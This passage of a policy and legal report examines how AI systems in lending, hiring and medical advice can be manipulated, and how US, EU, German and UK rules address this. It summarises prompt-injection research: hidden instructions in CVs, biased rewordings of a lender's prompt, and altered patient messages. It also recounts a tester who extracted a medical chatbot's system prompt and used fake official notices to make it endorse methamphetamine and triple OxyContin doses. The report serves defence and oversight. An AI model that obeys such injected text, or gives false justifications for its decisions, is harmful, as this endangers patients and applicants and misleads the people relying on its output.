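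Language models add another difficulty because small changes in wording can affect their decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, asked a language model to act as a mortgage underwriter and gave it details such as the applicant's credit score band and the size of the loan. They searched for rewordings of the lender's instructions that would make the model treat White applicants better than Black ones, repeatedly keeping the most effective versions and rewriting them. One version described a lender whose losses had come from borrowers unlike its best past customers.

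In that experiment, the manipulator would be someone who controls the lender's prompt, such as an employee or vendor, not an applicant. But a lender could use the same kind of search to test its own system by varying the text in applicants' letters and keeping the instructions fixed.

### What American supervisors ask of banks

From 2011, large American banks managed their models under federal guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

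SR 26-2 covers conventional scoring models, including those that use machine learning. Before using a model, a bank should test it, check the quality and relevance of its inputs, and have people with enough independence challenge the results. It should compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did, and keep monitoring the model as customers and data change. The same principles apply to vendor models, even if the vendor will not show the bank the code.

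None of this mentions adversarial inputs. A careful bank could include them in its tests of input quality, which would cover false income figures as well as technical attacks. Bank supervision has an advantage over security law here, because a bad input is a model risk whether or not it counts as a cyberattack.

Comparing predictions with outcomes detects only some manipulation. If borrowers inflate their scores, the bank will eventually see more defaults than the model predicted. But if a planted web page causes the bank to refuse a good borrower, there is no loan and so no outcome to compare. The bank could find that error only by reviewing refusals or by testing the system with its own planted pages.

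SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Within a single lending process, the guidance can therefore cover the scoring model that calculates the risk of default but not the language model that reads the salary from the payslip and passes it on. The bank should still check the salary as an input to the scoring model, but SR 26-2 leaves the choice of controls for the language model to the bank's general risk management.

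The guidance is also unenforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. But the agencies can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. They might act against a bank that lost heavily after ignoring repeated warnings about hidden text, but probably not against one that lost money on a few loans because of an unfamiliar trick.

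The agencies said in April that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request does not create duties, so any new expectations would have to come later.

In the meantime, OCC examiners can use the supervisory framework introduced by the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, adopted after an executive order. The framework itself (OCC, 2026) applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and it lists credit decisions among the uses it covers. It bases how strong a bank's controls should be on the consequences of failure, so a simple agent that can move money may need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts memos.

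According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework's cybersecurity section covers the integrity of data and models, and examiners may consider how much an agent has permission to do. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events is useful against manipulation because a screener or scoring tool can work well on 99 applications in 100 and fail on the one that somebody crafted to manipulate it. But the framework creates no requirements for banks and mostly describes what a bank "may" do.

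In June, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were pressing banks about AI. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, also have a new set of questions and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Banks may be more likely to test their systems when examiners ask about them than when they only have optional guidance.

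### Germany's approach under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of their information technology. In December 2025, Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (guidance on IT risks from using AI in financial firms). It treats an AI system as a network and information system under DORA, and the model inside it as software, so a bank must include both in its ordinary IT risk management.

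BaFin says that adversarial attacks can cause wrong decisions and that firms must protect AI systems against them during operation. Depending on how important the system is, a firm might simulate data poisoning and attacks through inputs, or hire testers to attack the system. If the firm bought the system, it could involve the vendor in these tests and ask for evidence of the results. BaFin also suggests filtering adversarial inputs and monitoring for unexpected decision patterns.

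BaFin's guidance leaves out the mathematics of the model, its development data and its validation, which are the main subjects of SR 26-2, the American guidance. A bank that followed only SR 26-2 might never test a well-validated scoring model against hidden text. Following only BaFin's guidance, a bank might protect a model from attack without finding out that it is a poor one. Large banks that operate in both countries have good reason to run both sets of tests on every lending system.

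BaFin's case study is about an assistant that helps staff write emails and presentations, not a credit model. BaFin warns that web pages can contain hidden instructions for the assistant. It suggests training staff, studying how the model responds to different prompts and restricting it accordingly. It also recommends checking and validating any documents the assistant retrieves information from.

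That last measure is hard to apply to lending, because a lender cannot approve an applicant's letter before the model reads it. BaFin also suggests limiting the use of language models in critical functions and having a person check the most important answers, both of which are easier to apply. A lender could, for example, let the model summarise a letter but not set the credit limit.

Like SR 26-2, BaFin's guidance is not binding. BaFin says that the text sets no supervisory expectations and disclaims any binding interpretation of DORA. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) summarises the guidance as a rule that AI systems "must be fully embedded" in existing governance and testing, which is a fair account of DORA itself, a law that does bind firms. The important difference from the American position is that the German guidance rests on a binding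 law with no exclusion for generative AI.

DORA also requires firms to report major incidents, and BaFin notes that these can include incidents in AI systems, since manipulation can do serious damage quickly. But under the detailed EU rules, an incident is more easily classified as major if it involves a break-in. If an incident affects a critical service, malicious unauthorised access can be enough to make it major. Without such access, the incident must meet at least two other thresholds, which can include a cost above €100,000. Borrowers who manipulate a lending model through the ordinary application page could cost a bank far more than that, but the incident would still have to meet a second threshold, such as harm to the integrity of the bank's data.

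### Other lenders and other supervisors

The FTC's Safeguards Rule applies to non-bank financial firms, which include many American lenders, such as mortgage companies and payday lenders. It requires these firms to protect the security and integrity of customer information, test their safeguards and oversee their service providers. Its definition of a security event includes "misuse" of an information system as well as unauthorised access. An applicant who gives a lender's model new instructions through the upload page is plausibly misusing the system.

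The rule has two weaknesses for this purpose. Its main duties protect customer information, and a rejected loan applicant may never become a customer. Its reporting duty is also narrower than its definition of a security event. A lender must notify the FTC only when someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 consumers without authorisation, and manipulating a score does not involve this.

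The cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services has a similar definition, which covers attempts to "misuse" a system. In October 2024 the department sent a letter on AI to the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises. It added no requirements, but told firms to include their own and their vendors' AI in the risk assessments the regulation already requires. Most of the letter's advice concerned data theft and criminals who use AI against a firm, for instance by faking an executive's voice. The letter gave little guidance on applicants who manipulate a lender's model.

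The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) defines a model more broadly than the American agencies do. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, covers models with qualitative inputs and outputs, whereas SR 26-2 covers only those that produce quantitative estimates. A language model that turns a borrower's letter into a written assessment can therefore fall under SS1/23. But the statement applies only to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

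The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British lenders treat customers, has relied on general rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the supervisors for waiting to see how AI developed. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI.

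### What a refused borrower can find out

Banking supervisors mainly protect banks and the financial system, so a borrower who wants to challenge a refusal caused by manipulation must rely on other laws. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles an applicant to the specific reasons for a refusal. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how each one counted against the applicant.

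In an earlier example in this report, a loan applicant's former business partner published a page to make a lender's model rate the applicant as a bad risk. The lender might give "unfavourable business history" as the reason for its decision. If the applicant has never missed a payment, that reason could make them suspicious, but they would not learn about the page from it.

A language model might also produce a reason unrelated to its decision. If it follows the instruction on the page, and the lender's software then lists "insufficient income" because that is a common reason for refusal, the notice would be wrong. The lender has a defence for inadvertent errors only if it had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them. A lender that never tested whether outsiders could change the model's decisions would find it harder to show that it had such procedures.

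The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives applicants the right to dispute errors in a credit bureau's file. If a lender refuses credit because of a bureau report, it must identify the bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute and must correct or delete information that it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. This process works well for removing a false debt that someone planted in the file, but it doesn't address errors that the lender's own model makes when the file is correct.

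A less familiar part of the FCRA is more useful to the applicant with the hostile web page. If a lender refuses consumer credit because of information from someone other than a credit bureau, the applicant can ask within 60 days for the "nature" of that information. The lender might have to reveal that it relied on an online allegation about the applicant's business, which would give the applicant something to search for. If a vendor collected the page and sold a report on the applicant to lenders, the vendor might count as a consumer reporting agency. It would then have to investigate disputes and follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy.

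These rights can also help someone whom a lender wrongly suspects of manipulation. A payslip produced by old payroll software may contain harmless invisible text, and a filter may reject it as an attack. The lender must still give a reason for the refusal. An applicant who learns that the lender could not verify their income can send a clean copy or ask the employer to confirm the salary.

Refusal notices don't help when manipulation raises a score, because the person who receives the loan has no reason to complain. People who are refused can sue under both Acts, but only for breaches of the statutory duties. A lender that gave accurate reasons and handled the data lawfully may owe nothing for relying on the web page. The applicant might then sue in negligence, where the harm from a refused loan is usually pure economic loss.

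### When a score is already a decision

EU law lets borrowers challenge the scoring company as well as the lender. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that it made no such decisions because it only calculated a score and banks decided whether to lend.

The case began when a bank refused a loan to a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score and erase the entry, which she considered wrong. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose how it weighted her data because that was a trade secret.

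In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court wanted to close a gap in protection, because the company that could explain the score would otherwise have escaped Article 22 by leaving the contract decision to the bank, which could not explain a score it had not calculated.

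A scoring company in SCHUFA's position must therefore have a legal ground for making automated decisions: a contract that makes them necessary, a law that authorises them with proper safeguards, or the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the score. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the court added that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much to disclose.

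For a borrower whose score someone else has manipulated, this is stronger protection than the American right to a reason. The borrower can ask which personal data the company used and how it affected the result, and then insist that a person review the decision. If the score dropped from 700 to 500 after the company added one web page, a proper explanation should show that. The reviewer would have to read the page itself, not just the model's summary of it.

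The borrower can also claim compensation under the GDPR on the same terms as a rejected job candidate, so they must show that the bank would have lent to them if the score had not been manipulated.

A 2023 consumer credit directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to base their assessments of borrowers on accurate information and to verify it where necessary before making a decision. Lenders may not use social networks as a source. When the assessment involves automated processing, consumers can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review without having to prove that the lender relied heavily on a score.

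The SCHUFA ruling does not make every vendor of lending software a decision-maker. SCHUFA used its own data and methods to produce scores that it sold to many banks. A vendor that only hosts a model for one bank and follows that bank's instructions is normally a processor under the GDPR. The borrower then has the right to contest the decision with the bank. If the bank pays compensation, it can try to recover the money from the vendor under their contract. If the vendor starts collecting information about borrowers for its own database and selling scores to other lenders, its position becomes much more like SCHUFA's. The distinction also affects who can investigate manipulation, because a vendor with its own database may be the only company that knows which web page changed the score.

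## Hiring decisions

The evidence on manipulated credit models comes from researchers who attacked the models, while the evidence on hiring also includes a count of manipulation by real applicants.

### What applicants hide in their CVs

Zhang and colleagues studied 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, which had removed names and contact details. Of these, 83,277 came from its candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 dated back as far as July 2019 and came from several employers' applicant tracking systems, the databases used to store and sort applications.

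The researchers built two detectors. The first looks for text a person could not see, for example because it is tiny or matches the background, and passes it to a language model that judges whether the hiding looks deliberate. The second gives a model that can read images a picture of each page and the text that software extracts from it, and the model lists anything that appears only in the text.

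Zhang and colleagues used the first detector for the count because it costs less than a hundredth as much to run. It flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. Hand-checked samples suggested that about 86% of its flags were correct, so perhaps 280 of those CVs were harmless. They call their estimate a lower bound, partly because they found no hidden text in 100 CVs that both detectors had passed. But a sample of 100 cannot rule out a miss rate as high as 3%, so the true share could be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

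In the two datasets, 90.5% and 95.7% of the flagged CVs contained only hidden keywords or claims, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Only about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction to a model. If security law covers only inputs that change a system's instructions, it misses most of what applicants hide. A court could still say that a hidden list of skills exploits a flaw, because it works only if the software reads text that a recruiter cannot see.

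Zhang and colleagues' figures show that the practice peaked and then declined, although their abstract says it has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In the employers' databases, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The estimated number of such CVs still grew in the newer dataset because more people applied. Some applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, presumably to fool simpler software that matched words.

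All the data came from one company, which now uses both detectors in its products. The data did not include hiring outcomes, so it cannot show whether hidden text got anyone an interview.

### Whether hidden text changes the result

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which two language models ranked ten invented candidates for an IT support job. In one test, all ten had the same experience, and one CV contained an instruction to rate its owner above the rest. That candidate rose by an average of 4.1 places on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 on GPT-4o-mini. A sentence of praise with no instruction worked just as well on DeepSeek, but raised the candidate by less than one place on GPT-4o-mini.

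In another test, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. On DeepSeek, a less experienced candidate who added the instruction rose by 6.5 places on average, so someone who started eighth would finish first or second. Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates this result.

The advantage of hiding text in a CV shrank as more candidates did it. Among equally experienced candidates, it almost disappeared once about eight in ten used hidden text. Only about 1% of real CVs seem to contain it, so the trick is probably close to its most effective in real hiring.

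An attack's success also depends on the model and its settings. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, paired real LinkedIn profiles with job postings and had models rate each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They tested 150 pairs and counted an attack as successful if it raised the rating. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded about 95% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting, but only about 20% at its high setting. These models are at least a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But an employer that chooses a faster, cheaper setting may still make its system more vulnerable.

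Real applicants seem to prefer hidden keywords, but these were the least effective attack on most models and usually succeeded between 7% and 23% of the time. They may work better on older software that filters CVs by keyword before a language model reads them. Hidden text that claimed to relax the job requirements was usually the most effective attack.

The researchers also asked three people with hiring experience to rate 61 pairs. In 19 pairs, all three agreed the candidate was unsuitable. On average, the models accepted about 5% of these candidates without an attack and 42% with one.

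Agreement was otherwise poor. The three people gave the same rating in only a third of cases, and three of the models agreed in only a fifth of a larger set. This is a problem for a rejected candidate who sues and has to show that they would have got the job without the manipulation, because the employer can answer that another recruiter or model might well have rejected them anyway.

### What defences cost honest applicants

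Mu and colleagues tested two defences. The first added a line to the model's instructions telling it to reject anyone who tried to cheat, and the second trained the model to detect instructions that did not belong in the text it was reading. Together, they cut the success rate of attacks by 26.3 percentage points, but the share of honest candidates that the model accepted fell from 46.2% to 26.8%. In a pool of 1,000 applicants with ten manipulators, the defences would stop two or three attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the model would accept about 190 fewer honest people.

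A more recent study, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), had better results from separating the CV from the model's instructions. Across four open-weight models tested on synthetic CVs, this separation reportedly cut compliance with embedded instructions from about 96% to below 6%. But one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, kept following the embedded instructions even with a warning and a marker between the words of the CV. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence, who would probably do better.

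In one study, the model's justification contained new problems, such as listing a missing qualification as met, in all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision. A recruiter therefore cannot rely on the model's explanation to reveal a manipulated score.

In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) reports that separation stopped every attack in a set of 104 synthetic documents, while filters alone let 16.7% through. But Barach used a simulated screener programmed to ignore any instruction in the separated text, which guaranteed the perfect score. Barach acknowledges this, and vendors should not cite the result as evidence that a real product is secure. The paper's advice to filter for concealment is more useful, because applicants can reword suspicious phrases but a concealment filter works whatever the hidden text says.

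### What an employer owes someone it wrongly flags

Even a good detector will flag honest people, because most applicants are honest. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job and ten of them have manipulated their CVs. The employer's detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990, which is about ten people. About half of the 19 flagged CVs therefore belong to honest applicants.

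Detectors of hidden text in CVs vary widely in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 CVs, 1% of which contained hidden text. One caught 87% of the manipulated CVs, but more than 99% of the CVs it flagged had not been manipulated. The other two missed at least 93% of the manipulated CVs. The researchers also checked 100 of the CVs that their own detectors all flagged, and all 100 had been manipulated. When only the first of their detectors flagged a CV, 40% of the flags were wrong, typically because of decorative text or fragments of a watermark left by conversion software.

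A private employer in the United States generally has few legal duties to an applicant who is wrongly flagged. It can reject someone for a mistaken reason without explaining why, unless doing so breaks a specific law, such as a ban on discrimination.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives some applicants more protection. If the flag appears in a report from a consumer reporting agency, the employer must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and the applicant can dispute it. Whether screening vendors count as such agencies is not settled. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, points to *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026. The plaintiffs are suing under this Act, and the defendant is a vendor whose software recommends candidates to recruiters. A vendor that tells other employers that an honest applicant tried to cheat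 may also face a defamation claim.

Applicants in the EU and the UK have stronger rights. As with a credit score, they can challenge an inaccurate flag and can normally ask for a person to review a fully automated rejection. If applicants ask for their data, the employer must normally disclose the flag. But an applicant who receives a standard rejection email will not know that a flag exists.

Barach advises employers to send flagged CVs to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. An employer could avoid most accusations by deleting hidden text from every CV and scoring what is left. Manipulators would then gain nothing from hidden text, and a stray watermark wouldn't count against an honest applicant. If the employer still wants to reject an applicant for dishonesty, it should first check the original file and ask the applicant for an explanation.

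### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on vendors of hiring software alleges discrimination, not manipulation of the software by applicants. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that employers rejected him every time, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

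Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal discrimination statutes did not cover it. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, disagreed in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. The statutes' definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. (Here "agent" means someone who acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent.) Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants.

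Lin gave the example of a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and does not tell the employers that use it. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they did not know what the tool did, so nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims were for disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice excludes a protected group at a higher rate.

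In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which allows other applicants aged forty or over to receive notice of the case and join it. Lin can still break up the group later. According to Chang, Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, though one person can submit many.

In March 2026 Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants, as HR Dive reported. On 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to continue, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that applicants in other states may therefore be able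 to use California law. Lin also held that a vendor's liability under that law is direct and does not depend on whether its customers are liable.

Lin dismissed a new race claim and a theory that Workday was itself liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age law question (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

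None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates or that Workday was any employer's agent. When Lin ruled on the motions to dismiss, she had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. In July, Fellows (2026) wrote in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that the case was still far from a final decision on the merits.

### The dispute over agency

Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for their agents' actions but does not make the agents themselves liable. It relied on a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late. She added that the Ninth Circuit had wanted to protect individual employees with limited resources, and that Workday was not one.

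Another objection comes from *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had supported Mobley's agency theory in court. In January 2025, it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Workday has used *Loper Bright* against the age claims, and Chang says it is conventional wisdom that the argument also applies to the agency theory.

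Chang replies that Lin never relied on the EEOC's view. The statutes do not define "agent", and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that undefined terms of this kind keep their ordinary common-law meaning. Under *Loper Bright*, courts must interpret the statute themselves, which leads them to the same meaning. This convincingly answers the objection about deference, but the common-law meaning creates another problem.

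At common law, an agent acts subject to the control of the person it represents. An employer cannot see inside Workday's model or direct how it scores each applicant. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer never uses it, and that employers keep this right because they can change the settings, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract.

But customers of ordinary business software often have the same powers, so they do not distinguish Workday from a company that sells spreadsheets. Chang distinguishes the two companies by how much weight the software carries in the decision. That is a sensible way to decide who should be liable, and it is close to Lin's reasoning, but it measures delegation more than control. An appeals court that treated control as important could disagree.

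Under Chang's test, a vendor is an agent of the employer if its software rejects people before a recruiter sees them, or if it only makes recommendations but recruiters almost always follow them. A vendor that only supplies a database of candidates is not an agent. Neither is a company that publishes an open-weight model which an employer downloads and runs. The company that built the language model inside a vendor's CV screener would probably not be an agent either, even if that model makes the screener easy to manipulate.

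California has adopted a rule similar to Lin's. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have defined an agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through an automated system. Chang argues that Lin, California's regulators and the plaintiffs' lawyers reached the same position independently, and that their agreement is strong evidence for it. But the regulators finished their rule after Lin's order, and the lawyers were arguing for their clients.

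Vendors may also object that this liability would cripple their industry. Chang answers that staffing agencies have operated under it for decades, and that vendors and employers can share the cost through indemnities.

### When manipulation counts as discrimination

Even if the agency theory succeeds, it will not help most applicants who miss out on a job to someone with a manipulated CV. Their rejection is unfair, but it is not based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic.

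A displaced applicant could try a disparate impact claim if people in their group use hidden text less often. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 0.8% of CVs from candidates with more than 20 years of experience, most of whom are presumably over 40. In the newer dataset, the rate was 1.4% for candidates with 15 to 20 years. If every attempt worked and one in ten applicants without hidden text got through, about 10.7% of the most experienced group would progress, compared with 11.3% of the 15-to-20-year group. That is a ratio of 95%, and American agencies usually treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The gap could be much wider for a job with very few places, because applicants who use hidden text could take most of them.

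Defences against manipulated CVs may be more likely to cause discrimination than the manipulation itself. Barach's detector checks for invisible characters that control text direction, and for words that mix alphabets. A CV containing Arabic or Hebrew can include direction characters for ordinary reasons, so an employer that automatically rejected flagged CVs might exclude more people of certain national origins. The detector raised no false alarms on 32 clean synthetic CVs, but that sample is too small to rule out the problem. Disabled applicants could face a similar risk if the software they use to write a CV leaves hidden text in the file.

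A recruiter could also manipulate the system from inside, for example by secretly telling it to avoid older applicants, which would be intentional discrimination. When Roy and colleagues gave models no rules about who could change the hiring criteria, the models obeyed unauthorised requests to shortlist a candidate about 65% of the time. Adding rules on users' permissions and marking where the user's request began and ended together cut this to about 1%.

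Federal agencies are unlikely to test disparate-impact theories soon, because an April 2025 executive order directed them to give such cases low priority. The order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue.

### What New York City, California and Colorado require

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an annual independent bias audit of tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring. The auditor compares how often the tool selects applicants, or how highly it scores them, by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law does not require anyone to test whether instructions hidden in a CV can change the result. A tool that followed every such instruction could pass the audit, as long as applicants from each group were about equally likely to include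 them.

California's October 2025 regulations prohibit discrimination through automated systems but do not require employers to test for it. If an applicant sues, the quality and results of any anti-bias testing can count as evidence. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, which would give someone investigating manipulation much more time than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

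California's separate privacy rules come closer to covering manipulation. From January 2027, businesses above certain sizes must generally let applicants opt out of technology that replaces, or largely replaces, human decisions about hiring. An employer can refuse if it uses the technology only to assess ability to do the job, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer could hardly claim that a screener works if applicants can choose their own scores. The rules do not specify a test for manipulation, but an employer that relies on this exception has a good reason to run one.

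Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, also dealt with discrimination, requiring employers to take reasonable care to prevent it and to assess their systems' performance and known limitations. It mentioned adversarial testing only as one way for a company to find and correct its own violation, which could give the company a defence. Fellows notes that the state revised the law in 2026, so an employer should check the current text before relying on that defence.

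An employer that already pays for a bias audit could ask the auditor to run the hidden-text test that buyers can use before accepting a screener. The auditor could also check whether the employer's detector wrongly flags some groups more often than others.

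## Medical triage and prescribing

Manipulated medical advice may seriously injure a patient, and courts compensate injury much more readily than the income a job applicant loses to a rival with a manipulated CV. Medical regulators can also demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale, but much of the software that gives medical advice never goes through their review.

### How easily researchers changed medical advice

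In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a language model. They ran 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea, three times on each of three models, both with and without an attack. In the attacks, a program altered the patient's message on its way to the model, as a malicious browser extension might, to make the model recommend a particular drug or supplement. In the most dangerous scenarios, the program also added invented research that supported the drug.

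The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an attack (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without one. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made it every time. Claude 3 Haiku made it in 30 of 36 conversations, but always refused to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to the pregnant patient. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the unsafe advice was still there two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

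The paper reports success rates of 91.7% (33 of 36) for scenarios with "extremely high" potential harm and 93.3% (42 of 45) for those with "high" potential harm, but it has probably swapped the two results. It lists five "extremely high" scenarios, which make 45 conversations, and four "high" ones, which make 36.

All three models were small and cheap. In October 2025 the researchers tried a similar attack on three leading models, using only the thalidomide scenario. It worked five times out of five on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times out of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs per model is a very small sample. An attack that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five runs about 5% of the time. AI companies have released several generations of models since then, so these results are a poor guide to what hospitals can buy now.

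The researchers also tested general-purpose models without the checks that a medical product might add, and no clinician reviewed the advice. A patient cannot get thalidomide just because a chatbot recommends it, but anyone can buy red ginseng, which the manipulated models recommended to patients with cancer or rectal bleeding.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that attackers can hide instructions in an image or its metadata, as well as in text. This is a risk for any hospital that lets a language model read scans.

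### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a public medical chatbot and a telehealth clinic. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive some state rules for a company that wants to test AI, if the company accepts certain conditions. The office and Doctronic signed their contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), in October 2025. It lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, a job that state law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The service was running by January 2026.

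Under the agreement, a patient first proves their identity through an outside company and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The AI reads the photo and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, but if they conflict or suggest a complication, it must pass the case to a physician. It can renew only drugs on a fixed list of about 190, and it cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled drugs such as opioids.

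For the first 250 patients, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks afterwards. After that, physicians review only 5–10% of renewals each month. If ten patients manipulated the system in a month and physicians picked 5% of renewals at random, there would be about a 60% chance that the physicians reviewed none of those ten patients' renewals.

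The agreement's cybersecurity clause requires "reasonable protections against data leaks" and measures such as integrity checks on software and information. Like much general security law, it mainly addresses stolen data, and it does not mention adversarial inputs.

### What Mindgard did to the public chatbot

Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI, tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026 and later described the results in *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*. The testers got the chatbot to disclose its hidden operating instructions, then gave it invented notices from official-sounding bodies. The chatbot treated the notices as genuine. It repeated false claims about vaccines, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment, and adopted three times the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin as its standard.

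When a patient asks to see one of Doctronic's physicians, the chatbot writes a clinical note for the physician to read before the appointment. In Mindgard's test, the note presented the tripled dose as the AI's own recommendation, with no sign that the patient had supplied the guideline behind it. Mindgard also found that the system stored the note, including the false dose, and added it to the same patient's later chats.

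Mindgard sent Doctronic the details on 23 January. An employee replied that the company had passed them to its internal team, but two days later an automated message closed the request. Mindgard wrote back that the problem remained and that it planned to publish. Another automated message closed the request, and Mindgard published its findings on 3 March.

### What the episode shows

Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, he called the Utah system "structurally different" because it could renew only what a clinician had already prescribed and checked doses against outside databases. He also told Axios (*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*) that Doctronic excludes controlled drugs from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation or note. Utah's AI office agreed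 that the flaws did not reflect the renewal system. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

Most of Doctronic's reply is convincing. It describes the kind of rule-bound checks on a model's actions that the NCSC recommends. If ordinary code compares the drug and dose with the pharmacy record, persuasion in the chat should not be able to triple the dose. OxyContin was also a dramatic example, and the pilot would have blocked it.

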